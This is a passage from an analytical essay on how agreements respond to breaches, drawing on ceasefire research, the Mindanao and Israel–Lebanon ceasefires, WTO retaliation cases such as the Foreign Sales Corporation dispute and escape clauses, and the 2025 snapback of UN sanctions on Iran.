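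*Liberal Peace Implementation and the Durability of Post-war Peace*, by the same researchers, uses the same database to study how long peace lasted after 34 accords. In ten cases, the signatories returned to armed conflict within a decade. Peace lasted longer where the parties carried out more of the accord, but a working verification mechanism was associated with a shorter peace after controlling for implementation and other factors. The paper calls this surprising and offers Cambodia as a possible explanation. Another possibility is that negotiators insist on verification where mistrust is worst. With only ten failures and many variables in each model, a few cases could produce the result. Peacekeepers had a weak positive effect, which was strongest where the parties had carried out little of the accord.

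Park's ceasefires date from 1989 to 2008, and the parties signed 35 of them while the war was still going on. For each ceasefire, Park recorded the first date on which a signatory's forces took part in violence. Like a ceasefire commission, Park had to decide which reports of violence to accept, and counted a report only if a non-combatant confirmed it or more than one party acknowledged it.

Park found that committees whose decisions require the parties' consensus had no significant effect on the risk of violation. Signatories violated 90% of the ceasefires that provided for such a committee, half of them within 11 days. There are two reasons to discount this as evidence against joint commissions. First, the estimate is very imprecise. In the model with the most provisions, counting from the date when each ceasefire took effect, Park's figures are compatible with a committee halving the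 risk of violation or almost doubling it. Second, Park measured the time to the first violation, which is when a commission's work begins. A committee that investigated forty shootings and kept every one from turning into a battle would count as a failure on the day of the first shooting. Fortna measured whether war resumed, which is a fairer test of a commission.

Many of the committees may not have existed when the shooting started, and Park's data do not show whether they did. Eight ceasefires broke down on the day they took effect. In 31% of those that were eventually violated, the parties acted inconsistently with the terms between the signing and the start date. Tajikistan's 1994 ceasefire dealt with this problem sensibly. It was to take effect only when UN observers had deployed, so the parties signed it on 17 September but it began on 20 October.

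Clauses that tell a third party to enforce the ceasefire look more useful. Signatories violated half of the ceasefires that had one, usually within about a month. In Park's first models, such a clause cuts the risk of violation by 78% or 79%, depending on whether time is counted from signing or from when the ceasefire takes effect. When the models include flexibility provisions, the estimated reductions are still about 70% and 74%, but they are no longer statistically significant. Park reports that the effect disappears, but it would be more accurate to call it uncertain, because a sample of 50 is too small to settle the matter.

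Park's main finding concerns flexibility. Each ceasefire scores one point for each of the following:

- a clause allowing amendments on a specific issue
- a clause allowing amendments to the agreement as a whole
- a promise of further talks on its details
- a promise of negotiations on new issues
- the absence of a statement that it is binding

Each extra point is associated with a 32% higher risk of violation measured from signing, or 46% measured from the date the agreement takes effect. Park argues that a side expecting to renegotiate has a reason to fight for a better position first. Park also notes that the usual case for flexibility assumes a repeated game, like the one between Norra and Sund. Sund can survive one season of Norra's overfishing and punish Norra the next, but a rebel army that has handed in its weapons may not survive a single betrayal.

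None of the five items is a suspension or restart rule, so this finding is not evidence against such rules. Ceasefires most often score a point for lacking a binding statement, as 41 of the 50 do. Park cautions against treating the link as causal, and parties who sign half-heartedly may both leave terms open and break their word soon after. The finding does suggest a risk in restart rules that provide only for new talks, because each side could use force to improve its bargaining position beforehand.

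Other research looks at what happens after a peace process fails. Kartsonaki, Fontana and Wolff's *Mechanisms for Dialogue* (2022) presents dialogue mechanisms as a way to prevent civil wars from recurring. A later University of Birmingham brief from the same project, *How to Prevent Civil War Recurrence*, reports that a third of conflicts within states recur within five years of an accord. It estimates that UN leadership and provisions for including women together reduce the probability of recurrence by 37%. The project's fourteen case studies cover only processes that relapsed but eventually ended in a negotiated settlement, so they can show how parties repaired an agreement but not which repairs fail.

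Karreth and colleagues, in *International Third Parties and the Implementation of Comprehensive Peace Agreements*, extend the period covered to 2015 and find support for the argument that outside parties help get signatories to meet their obligations. Researchers in Zurich and Oslo published the Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset in 2023, which lists about 2,200 ceasefires between 1989 and 2020. Park's sample of 50 written agreements, all in English, is therefore small and unusual.

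Most of these studies measure whether an agreement provided for a commission, a monitor or a guarantor. Few isolate clauses that suspend an obligation after a finding of breach, or clauses that restore it. They therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how parties establish a breach, but very little about whether the response deters breaches.

### Mindanao: a known breach and no agreed response

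The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) fought the Philippine government for decades over self-rule for the Muslims of Mindanao, the country's southern island. Coronel-Ferrer, Evangelista and Åkebo trace the ceasefire process from 1996 to 2014 in a chapter of Clayton, Mason and colleagues' *Ceasefires* (2025). The two sides signed a general ceasefire in July 1997 and gradually set up bodies to oversee it. Each side appointed a coordinating committee, and the two committees met jointly to investigate complaints. Local monitoring teams later put people closer to the incidents, and cases that the committees could not settle went to the negotiating panels. A Malaysian-led team of international monitors arrived in October 2004.

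The two sides also set up a joint group to deal with kidnappers and other criminals who hid in MILF areas. Before a police raid, the group could warn the MILF to move its fighters, which reduced the chance that an unintended clash would look like a breach. The group prevented some of the hardest incidents, while most of the other arrangements dealt with incidents after they happened.

The committees already existed when the Philippine government launched major offensives against the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) in 2000 and 2003, but they could not restrain a government that had decided to fight. The 2008 breakdown began with a political dispute over a memorandum giving a future Muslim authority wide powers over land. The negotiators had agreed on the text and were due to sign it on 5 August, but the Philippine Supreme Court blocked the signing the day before. Several MILF commanders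 then attacked towns in North Cotabato and Lanao del Norte, and the army went after them. The fighting drove hundreds of thousands of people from their homes.

Everyone knew which commanders had led the attacks, but the procedure failed because the parties disagreed about whether the MILF was responsible and what should follow. The MILF leadership said that it had not ordered the attacks and that the ceasefire bodies should deal with them. The government demanded that the MILF hand over the commanders, and the MILF refused. The ceasefire had no rule for deciding which side was right. The government dissolved its negotiating panel in September, and the last of the international monitors left at the end of November, while the fighting continued.

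There was no restart rule either, so the parties improvised. On 23 July 2009 the government suspended its military operations, and two days later the MILF did the same. They then negotiated the return of the machinery piece by piece. In September they agreed to create a contact group of foreign governments and non-governmental organizations to support the talks, and in October they added the protection of civilians to the monitors' duties. The monitors came back in February 2010, about 15 months after leaving. A comprehensive peace agreement followed in March 2014.

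A second crisis tested the rebuilt system in January 2015, when police commandos entered MILF territory at Mamasapano to seize a wanted bomb-maker without coordinating with the ceasefire committees. The fighting killed 44 commandos, along with MILF fighters and several civilians. The committees and monitors helped to arrange a halt, and the ceasefire survived. But the clash led the national legislature, which was outside the ceasefire procedure, to stall the law on Muslim self-rule. It did not pass the law until 2018.

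The fact-finding arrangements were broadly similar in 2008 and 2015, apart from the additions. But in 2015 both leaderships stood to lose a signed peace agreement, whereas in 2008 the court had just blocked an agreement. This fits the view in Peaceworks that political commitment matters more than the design of the monitoring body, although two crises are too few to prove it.

### Israel and Lebanon: a committee without a stated consequence

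The arrangement that halted the war between Israel and Hezbollah took effect on 27 November 2024. Hezbollah, a Lebanese armed movement, was not a party to it. Lebanon's government agreed to prevent Hezbollah and other armed groups from attacking Israel, and Israel agreed not to carry out offensive operations against targets in Lebanon. Israel was to withdraw its troops from southern Lebanon within 60 days, while the Lebanese army took over their positions.

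The United States chairs a committee known as the Mechanism, whose other members are France, Israel, Lebanon and UNIFIL, the UN peacekeeping force in southern Lebanon. The committee therefore combines a commission of the parties, an outside monitor and something close to a guarantor. Israel and Lebanon are to report alleged violations to the Mechanism and UNIFIL, and they keep the right to go directly to the UN Security Council. The Mechanism is to monitor and verify the commitments and help ensure their enforcement.

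The text does not define enforcement. It sets no deadline for a finding, lists no penalties and has no provision for suspending or restoring an obligation. The commitments leave each state's right of self-defence intact. In practice, a state that alleges a violation can decide for itself whether to respond with force, without waiting for the committee. By contrast, the law of countermeasures does not allow a state to respond with force.

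Israel is also far more able than Lebanon to use that freedom. It can strike a suspected weapons store within minutes of identifying it. Lebanon cannot respond in kind to an Israeli air strike and has to rely on the Mechanism and the Security Council, where the committee's chair holds a veto. If Israel's intelligence is wrong, the agreement gives Lebanon no remedy.

The parties extended the withdrawal deadline to 18 February 2025, but Israel kept troops at five positions inside Lebanon after that date. It also continued to strike what it described as Hezbollah's efforts to rearm, while Lebanon accused it of violating the ceasefire. In November 2025 an Israeli strike near Beirut killed Hezbollah's military chief of staff. The following month Israel and Lebanon each added a civilian representative to the Mechanism, whose members had until then been mostly military officers. This account is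 reliable only up to December 2025, when the Mechanism was still meeting, Israel still held the five positions, and neither government had accepted any agreed penalty for a breach.

UNIFIL, the Mechanism's main independent source of information, was also due to leave. In August 2025 the Security Council extended the force's mandate for the last time, to 31 December 2026, and gave it a year after that to withdraw.

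## Step-by-step and proportionate suspension: the trade rules

The committee overseeing the Lebanon ceasefire can report a violation, but the agreement attaches no penalty to its reports. By contrast, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules set a deadline for almost every step from complaint to penalty, and arbitrators can decide the dollar amount of the penalty.

WTO members promise each other, among other things, to keep their tariffs below agreed ceilings. Trade lawyers call these promises concessions. When a member breaks the rules, a member harmed by the breach may suspend some concessions in return, usually by charging higher duties on the offender's goods. Article 23 of the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* requires the harmed member to win its case and obtain authorization first.

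### From complaint to higher duties

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Consultations | The accused member replies within 10 days and starts talks within 30; after 60 days the complainant may ask for a panel |
| Panel of three | Normally six months to report to the parties, and at most nine from the panel's creation to the report's circulation |
| Adoption | Within 60 days of circulation, unless a party appeals |
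| Appeal, on points of law only | 60 days, or 90 at most, then adoption within 30 |
| Time to comply | Agreed by the parties or set by an arbitrator, with a guideline of no more than 15 months from adoption |
| Compliance review, if the parties disagree about whether the offender has complied | 90 days |
| Talks on compensation | The complainant may seek suspension if they fail within 20 days of the end of the time to comply |
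| Authorization to suspend | Within 30 days of the end of the time to comply |
| Arbitration, if the offender disputes the amount | Within 60 days of the end of the time to comply, with no suspension in the meantime |

Disputes over perishable goods move faster. If Sund brought a WTO complaint about Norra's fish, it could ask for a panel after 20 days, and the panel would aim to report within three months.

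All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which creates the panel, adopts its report and authorizes suspension unless every member present agrees not to. Blocking any of these steps therefore requires the complainant's agreement. The accused member cannot veto a finding alone, unlike an accused party in a ceasefire commission made up only of the parties.

Article 22.4 requires the suspension to be "equivalent" to the harm. The complainant should first try to suspend concessions in the same sector as the breach. If that would be impracticable or ineffective, it may suspend them in another sector, and in serious cases under another agreement, for instance by ceasing to protect the offender's patents and copyrights. The arbitrators check the total amount suspended but not the choice of products, and neither side can ask for a second arbitration.

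Article 22.8 contains the restart rule, which allows suspension only until the offender removes the measure, provides a solution to the harm or reaches a settlement with the complainant. The article does not specify who certifies that the offender has complied. Either side can ask for a compliance review, but no rule determines which of them must, so an offender can change its law, declare itself compliant and still face the retaliatory duties.

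The deadlines also conflict. A compliance review takes 90 days, but the Dispute Settlement Body is supposed to authorize suspension within 30 days after the compliance period ends. Governments usually avoid this conflict by agreeing on the order of steps in each case.

Even without a compliance review, the time limits for an appealed case add up to about 31 months: two for consultations, twelve for the panel and appeal, fifteen for compliance and two for arbitration. The offender owes nothing for the harm it does in that time, and if it repeals the measure on the last permitted day, it faces no suspension. In the fishing game, this would let Norra overfish for two seasons, stop just before the penalty and keep the whole gain.

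### The Foreign Sales Corporation dispute

The dispute over American tax breaks for exporters began with a scheme that the United States introduced in 1971. A panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, found in 1976 that the scheme was an illegal export subsidy, but governments did not adopt the ruling until 1981. The United States replaced the scheme with foreign sales corporations in 1984, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2003). These were subsidiaries that American companies could export through to cut their tax bills.

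USTR's *Tax Treatment for "Foreign Sales Corporations"* records that the European Union requested consultations on 18 November 1997. The Dispute Settlement Body adopted a ruling against the United States on 20 March 2000. That November, Congress replaced the tax break with another that worked in much the same way. A compliance review found that the new law was also a prohibited subsidy, and the Dispute Settlement Body adopted that finding on 29 January 2002.

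The arbitrators set the amount in August 2002, and on 7 May 2003 the Dispute Settlement Body authorized the EU to charge duties of 100% on $4,043 million of American goods a year. The EU held off while Congress considered repeal. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2193/2003* (2003) then set an extra duty of only 5% from 1 March 2004, rising by one percentage point a month to 17% in March 2005.

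According to the Congressional Research Service's *European Trade Retaliation* (2006), jewellery and precious stones made up 36% of the trade the EU targeted, and the list largely spared the parts and machinery that European factories needed. In an earlier dispute over steel, the EU had aimed its list at swing states in the American presidential election, because the president could end that breach himself. Only Congress could end this one, which may be why the EU spread the harm more widely.

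Congress had not held a floor vote on repeal when the duties began. The Senate passed its bill by 92 votes to 5 in May 2004, the House followed in June, and President Bush signed the American Jobs Creation Act in October. By then the tax break had lasted more than four years after the first WTO ruling. The duty reached 14% in December.

If imports stayed level, the EU would have collected about $320 million over those ten months. The tax break that broke the rules was worth about $4 billion a year to American exporters, far more than the duties cost, yet Congress still repealed it. The rising schedule may have helped, since every month of delay made the duty higher. Repeal was also fairly easy to accept because the same act gave American manufacturers a new tax deduction. The timing suggests that the duties had some effect, but one case is not enough to separate their effect from the deduction's.

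### The conditional return

The new American law let exporters keep 80% of the benefit in 2005 and 60% in 2006, and protected some existing contracts indefinitely. The EU lifted its duties on terms that would bring them back. It could instead have kept them in place because of the remaining benefits, or lifted them and started a new case from the beginning.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation amending and suspending the application of Regulation* (2004) set out the terms on 22 December 2004. The duties would return on 1 January 2006, or 60 days after the WTO confirmed that the remaining measures were illegal, whichever came later. The rate would be a flat 14% on a shorter list of goods, which cut the suspension to about 60% of the authorized level because the remaining breach was smaller. The duties would return unless the EU's member governments voted to stop them,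 so this was a snapback that only one side controlled. The Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 171/2005* (2005) on 31 January 2005, and the duties lapsed retroactively from 1 January.

The Commission said it lifted the duties to recognize what Congress had done, to encourage the United States to comply in other disputes, and to avoid imposing countermeasures without a ruling against the new law. It also noted that the United States had refused to do the same in a dispute over beef. The EU had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, lost the case, and in 2003 passed a new law that it said complied. The United States did not accept this and kept its duties, reading the same restart rule in the opposite way from the EU.

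In February 2006 the WTO's appeal judges ruled against the remaining US export tax breaks, and the EU prepared to bring back the duties on 16 May, this time on $2.4 billion of goods. American officials complained that the EU was really retaliating for an American case against subsidies to Airbus. The EU could answer that it had published in advance the condition for bringing back the duties, and that the WTO ruling met it.

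Congress repealed the protection for existing contracts on 11 May, five days before the deadline. On 15 May the Council of the European Union adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 728/2006* (2006), "suspending and conditionally repealing" the duties. President Bush signed the repeal two days later, and the Commission confirmed the end of the duties on 30 May. The dispute had taken eight and a half years. The conditional return of the duties saved the EU from seeking a new authorization and gave Congress a deadline.

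### What "equivalent" measures

The dispute shows the procedure well but is a poor guide to equivalence, because the arbitrators also applied the WTO's subsidies agreement. That agreement allows "appropriate countermeasures" against prohibited export subsidies. The $4 billion roughly matched the value of the subsidy, but the harm to European trade was probably smaller, since American exporters also competed with firms from elsewhere. In a submission published by USTR, the United States told the arbitrators that the sum was neither appropriate nor equivalent. *United States—Tax Treatment for "Foreign Sales Corporations"*, a legal commentary on the decision, calls the arbitrators' approach unconventional because it emphasized the incentive to comply.

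In most disputes, the arbitrators estimate how much trade the complainant has lost. In *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, Tijmes finds that the general purpose of suspension in WTO rulings is to induce compliance, but that restoring the balance of concessions usually takes priority in setting the level of suspension. Like a countermeasure limited to the victim's injury, a suspension that only restores the balance may be too small to deter defection.

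### How often it has worked

Authorized retaliation is rare. Members have filed more than 600 complaints since 1995, and most of them never reached this stage. Rosendorff and Milner observe that governments often settle before any punishment applies. These are some of the best-known cases that got as far as an arbitrated amount:

| Measure and complainant | Annual amount | Duties applied? | What followed |
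|---|---|---|---|
| EU banana quotas (United States) | $191 million | Yes, in 1999 | The EU changed its rules and the duties ended |
| EU ban on hormone-treated beef (United States) | $116 million | Yes, in 1999 | The EU kept the ban and in 2009 agreed to admit more hormone-free beef |
| US export tax breaks (EU) | $4,043 million | Yes, in 2004, at low rates | Congress repealed them in two stages |
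| US Byrd Amendment (EU) | Recalculated each year | Yes, in 2005 | Congress repealed it in 2006, but payments under it continued |
| US cotton subsidies (Brazil) | Set by a formula | No | The United States paid Brazil to hold off |
| US restrictions on online gambling (Antigua and Barbuda) | $21 million | No | The United States kept the restrictions |
| US meat labelling rules (Canada and Mexico) | About $1 billion | No | Congress repealed the rules for beef and pork within two weeks of the award |

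The cases in the table are not a random sample, so they cannot show a success rate. Cases that reach retaliation are also the hardest to resolve, since governments that were willing to comply had already done so. Even among these, the results are mixed. Congress repealed the labelling rules before any duties took effect, whereas the EU faced duties on its food exports for over a decade and never lifted its ban on hormone-treated beef.

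The Byrd Amendment dispute shows one way to keep a suspension proportionate as the breach changes. Under that law, the United States gave the money from certain import duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. The EU's permitted response was set at a share of each year's payments. Before each change, the EU was to notify the WTO of the new level, the duty rate, the products and the trade affected, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties on imports* (2005). The Council of the European Union then adopted *Council Regulation (EC) No 673/2005* (2005), which was still in force in May 2010, four years after Congress voted to repeal the law, because American customs officials were still distributing money from earlier imports.

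### Since December 2019

Three of the seven members of the WTO's Appellate Body must hear each appeal. A losing party cannot block a report, but the Dispute Settlement Body appoints the Appellate Body's members by ordinary consensus, so any government can block an appointment. The United States, which accused the Appellate Body of exceeding its powers, blocked every new appointment. By 11 December 2019 only one member was left.

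Panels still issue reports, but under Article 16.4 the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider a report for adoption until any appeal is complete. No appeal can be completed while the Appellate Body has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can appeal and stop the procedure before it reaches the penalty. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore. The United States did it in January 2023, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs.

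Governments have found two partial substitutes. In 2020 the EU, China, Canada, Brazil and others agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, which Article 25 of the WTO's dispute rules permits. This helps only when both sides have joined the agreement or agree to arbitrate. In 2021 the EU changed its own law so that it could retaliate when an opponent blocks a case by appealing and refuses arbitration. Where neither substitute applies, a government found in breach can now avoid a penalty by appealing.

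### Lawful suspension: safeguards

A WTO member can also suspend a concession without breaking any rule. If a surge in imports causes or threatens serious injury to a domestic industry, the Agreement on Safeguards lets the government restrict those imports for up to four years, or eight with an extension. If the restriction will last more than a year, the government must loosen it at regular intervals. Before restricting the same product again, it must wait as long as the restriction lasted, and in most cases at least two years.

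The government must also offer compensation to the exporting countries. If the two sides cannot agree within 30 days, the exporters may suspend substantially equivalent concessions. But they cannot do so during the safeguard's first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard follows the rules.

A government can also avoid retaliation for an unlawful safeguard tariff if it withdraws the tariff in time. President Bush imposed safeguard tariffs on steel in March 2002. The EU won its case against them and prepared duties on about $2 billion of American exports. Bush withdrew the tariffs in December 2003, before the EU's duties began, but American steelmakers had already had 21 months of protection.

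### Why an escape has to cost something

Rosendorff and Milner explain why governments would want such clauses. When leaders sign a trade agreement, they can't know how hard their own industries will later press for protection. Without a lawful way out, a government under intense pressure has to breach the agreement, and the retaliation may bring all of it down. Such a clause lets the government suspend a promise for a while, accept a penalty for doing so and return with its reputation intact. Its partners accept this because they may need the same relief later.

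But a country should have to pay a fee to use an escape clause. In the fishing treaty with perfect detection, Norra loses about 3.4 from a two-season suspension, more than its normal gain of 2 from overfishing. Suppose that in one season in ten, disease kills Norra's farmed fish and the gain rises to 8, so it overfishes and accepts the suspension. Now add an escape clause that lets Norra overfish lawfully for a season if it pays Sund a fee. If the fee is below 2, Norra uses the clause every season and the limit no longer restrains it. If the fee is above 3.4, Norra would rather breach. With a fee of 3, Norra uses the clause only in disease seasons, and the fee exactly covers what Sund loses from the overfishing.

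Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. The longer an agreement is likely to last, the harder governments bargain over its terms, because they expect to live with the result for decades. An escape clause lowers the stakes by letting a government get temporary relief from a bad bargain. However, their formal model has two identical countries, so it does not show what happens when using the clause burdens one country much more than the other.

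Governments also know more about their own politics than their partners do. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, assume that only the government itself can see how much pressure it faces. They consider an agreement with a low tariff ceiling for normal times and an escape clause that allows a higher one in exceptional times. If governments lose nothing by using the escape clause, they will always claim that times are exceptional, so the low ceiling will have no effect and the clause will be worthless.

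They examine three ways of adding a cost:

- The government must charge exactly the higher tariff, which is more than a government under little pressure would want.
- It must pay its trading partner. In the fishing treaty, a fee of 3 means that Sund never has to investigate whether the disease was real, because Norra will pay only when it gains more than 3.
- It must wait before using the clause again, so that using it in an ordinary year risks leaving the government without it in a bad one.

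The waiting period may need to be long. Suppose Norra's escape clause is free to use but closes for a time after each use, and the penalty for a breach is heavy enough to make Norra comply while the clause is closed. If the chance of disease is the same as before and next season is again worth 0.9 of this one, the wait must last at least five seasons to stop Norra from using the clause in normal years.

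Bagwell and Staiger offer this as the first formal explanation for the waiting period in the Agreement on Safeguards. It also makes the three-year delay in retaliation less puzzling, since the waiting period penalizes the government using a safeguard even when nobody retaliates. But antidumping duties are a less burdensome option because they require no compensation. Governments may charge them on goods that foreign firms sell below their normal value if the sales injure a domestic industry. Rosendorff and Milner predict that governments will use the less burdensome escapes more often, and WTO members have opened thousands of antidumping investigations but only a few hundred safeguard investigations.

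Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether such flexibility helps. They compared countries that were equipped to use antidumping duties with countries that were not, and tried to account for the possibility that governments already committed to trade are more likely to set up an antidumping system. Countries with better access to antidumping were more likely to join the WTO, accepted tighter tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the claim that escape clauses make deeper agreements possible. It is weaker evidence on whether governments should have to give something up to use an escape clause, because antidumping requires them to give up less than the alternatives do.

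### Can a rich state buy its way out?

If an escape clause lets a state set aside a commitment by giving something up in return, the penalty for a breach might work in the same way. In *Pricing Compliance*, Brewster (2013) argues that a formal remedy can make a breach easier. When the remedy is too small to deter a breach, a state that accepts it may start to look cooperative to other governments, even though it has not kept its original promise. Its reputation then suffers less than it would if the treaty had no remedy.

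The cotton dispute came closest to an open sale of the right to break the rules. Brazil won the right to retaliate against American cotton subsidies. From 2010 the United States paid about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers, and in 2014 it settled the case with a final $300 million. The United States changed some of its programmes, but for years it paid Brazil while the subsidies continued. Other cotton-growing countries had no claim to the money because they had not brought the case, so a country can pay much less for a breach than the total harm it causes.

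A small complainant may be unable to retaliate in a way that hurts the other country. Antigua and Barbuda, with about 100,000 people, won its case against American restrictions on online gambling. Higher duties on American goods would have raised prices for its own consumers and gone almost unnoticed in the United States. The arbitrators therefore let Antigua suspend its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property, up to $21 million a year, but Antigua never did so.

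The reply to this objection is that letting a state accept a penalty and continue its breach keeps it inside the agreement. Brewster separates breaching a treaty's main promises from refusing to accept its remedies, and a state that breaches the promises but accepts the remedies remains part of the system. In the beef dispute, the EU kept its ban on hormone-treated meat, accepted the duties imposed in response and went on using the WTO's courts for other disputes, including the one over export tax breaks. European voters did not want the meat, and a penalty harsh enough to end the ban might have turned them against the WTO itself.

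The reply works best when the harm is financial, the victim can retaliate effectively, and both sides would lose a lot if the agreement collapsed. It is less convincing from the victim's point of view, because suspension does not compensate anyone. European exporters who had lost sales to subsidized American rivals got nothing from a duty on American jewellery. Under the WTO's rules, an offender that pays also still has to change its law, because Article 22.1 makes both compensation and suspension temporary and states a preference for full implementation.

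The reply also assumes that the offender accepts the penalty, which a losing government can now often avoid by appealing.

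## Automatic suspension: the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran

The powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a penalty that Iran's friends could not block. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the others lifted sanctions, including those of the UN Security Council. If any of those powers later complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off. Three European governments used this snapback in August 2025.

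### The two stages

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, included Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran's main promises were to limit enrichment, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Weapons need about 90%, and the deal limited Iran to 3.67%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, checked that Iran complied.

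The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and ended the sanctions the Council had imposed since 2006. The relief began on 16 January 2016, once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first steps. The resolution calls this a termination, but it worked more like a suspension because the resolution also includes a procedure for restoring the sanctions.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The Joint Commission, where all the participants sit, tries to resolve the complaint | 15 days, or longer if everyone agrees |
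| Foreign ministers take it up, or a three-member advisory board, or both at once | 15 days, and ministers may extend their part if everyone agrees |
| The Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days |
| The Security Council votes on whether to continue the relief | 30 days from the complainant's notice |

The first three steps, all within the deal, take 35 days in total. The Council stage adds 30 days, bringing the whole procedure to 65 days, compared with about 31 months for an appealed trade dispute.

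Each side in the dispute names one member of the advisory board, and the third member is independent. The board's opinion is not binding. If the complainant is still dissatisfied after 35 days, it may stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part". It may also notify the Security Council of what it believes to be "significant non-performance". The deal does not define that phrase, and nobody has to confirm the complainant's belief. An accusation can therefore trigger the snapback, whereas the fishing treaty required a panel's finding.

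After the notice, any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody does so within ten days, the Council's president must. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by midnight Greenwich time after the thirtieth day, the old sanctions apply again. They do not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed with Iran, provided the business was lawful under the deal. Without that protection, the possibility of a snapback might have deterred companies from the trade that the deal promised Iran.

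### Turning the veto round

A government that wants the Security Council to impose sanctions normally needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the negotiators feared a permanent member would protect Iran if Iran cheated.

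Under Resolution 2231, the Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, not on whether to reimpose sanctions. Governments that want the relief to continue therefore need nine votes, and any one of the United States, the United Kingdom and France can veto the resolution. Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to preserve the relief, because blocking the resolution brings the sanctions back. WTO members authorize suspensions by a similarly reversed vote.

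Russia and China accepted this in advance by voting for the resolution, which the Council adopted unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). In return, the arrangement was temporary. The resolution was to end on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Council would then drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda. If the old sanctions returned before that date, however, they would stay in force.

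### From the American exit to the European notice

The United States was the first participant to abandon its commitments. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although Iran was complying, as Davenport notes in the Just Security interview. Iran kept to the limits for another year, then set them aside in five steps about two months apart, between May 2019 and January 2020. The steps covered its uranium stockpile, enrichment level, centrifuge research, enrichment at the underground site of Fordow and number of centrifuges.

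On 14 January 2020 France, Germany and the United Kingdom referred Iran to the Joint Commission. The first stage was supposed to last 15 days. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that the participants extended it on 23 January, then extended it indefinitely on 4 February. The complaint never reached the later stages.

In August 2020 the United States tried to trigger the snapback because a UN arms embargo on Iran was about to expire. In a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, the United States argued that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not remove that right. The Council's president replied that the United States was no longer a participant, and took no action. The embargo expired that October.

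Iran's programme kept growing. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites and scientists, and the United States bombed Fordow and other facilities. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. When the Europeans sent their notice on 28 August, they put Iran's stockpile at more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the deal's limit. It included several hundred kilograms enriched to 60% that inspectors could no longer locate. Security Council Report, an independent organization that follows the Council, gives these figures in *Iran* (2025).

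On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Chinese and Russian proposal to extend the deal by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich time on the night of 27–28 September. It was still the evening of the 27th in New York, so official accounts give both dates.

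Neither resolution came near the nine votes needed to pass, so no Western government had to use its veto. The reversed vote still decided the outcome, because if the Europeans had needed a new resolution to impose sanctions, Russia or China could have vetoed it even if every other member had voted in favour.

### Sanctions that two permanent members do not recognize

Iran, Russia and China declared the snapback void. Sedehi's *UN Sanctions on Iran* sets out their main arguments. The three countries said the Europeans had skipped most of the deal's steps for resolving disputes, and had lost the right to complain by failing to deliver the economic benefits they owed Iran. They also accused the Europeans of bad faith for pressing ahead after Iran had reached a new agreement with the IAEA.

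The Europeans pointed to their referral of January 2020 and argued that the resolution requires only a notice from a participant. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records the British representative making the second argument before the vote. The wording of the resolution's binding paragraphs favours the Europeans, since it only "encourages" participants to use the deal's own procedure. But the deal, which is annexed to the resolution, calls for the notice to describe good-faith efforts to exhaust that procedure. The Europeans had also made their position harder to defend, since, as Sedehi points out, they had rejected Iran's reasons for reducing its compliance because Iran had not exhausted the same steps.

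The resolution names no court or other body to settle the disagreement. Most Council members treat the sanctions as binding. Russia and China say that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and took the subject off the Council's agenda. Both sides apply the same text but disagree about whether one letter in August was valid.

Under the reversed vote, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but they can still obstruct enforcement because the committee that oversees the sanctions decides by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), the committee had held no meetings by June 2026. It had let through 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, but it had approved neither an American update to the list of sanctioned people and companies nor the eight experts the UN had proposed to investigate violations. The dispute spread to the Council's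 other committees, and by August the members still had not agreed who would chair them that year.

On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to renew the expert panel's mandate. The vote was 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports that the Western governments might set up a monitoring team outside the Council, as they did after Russia ended UN monitoring of North Korea. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new monitoring body, according to Massoud's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026).

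Such a team could document violations, but it could not make Russia or China respect the sanctions. VOA quotes the American ambassador as accusing Russia of violating the restored arms ban by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, but Russia does not accept that the ban exists.

### Did the threat restrain Iran?

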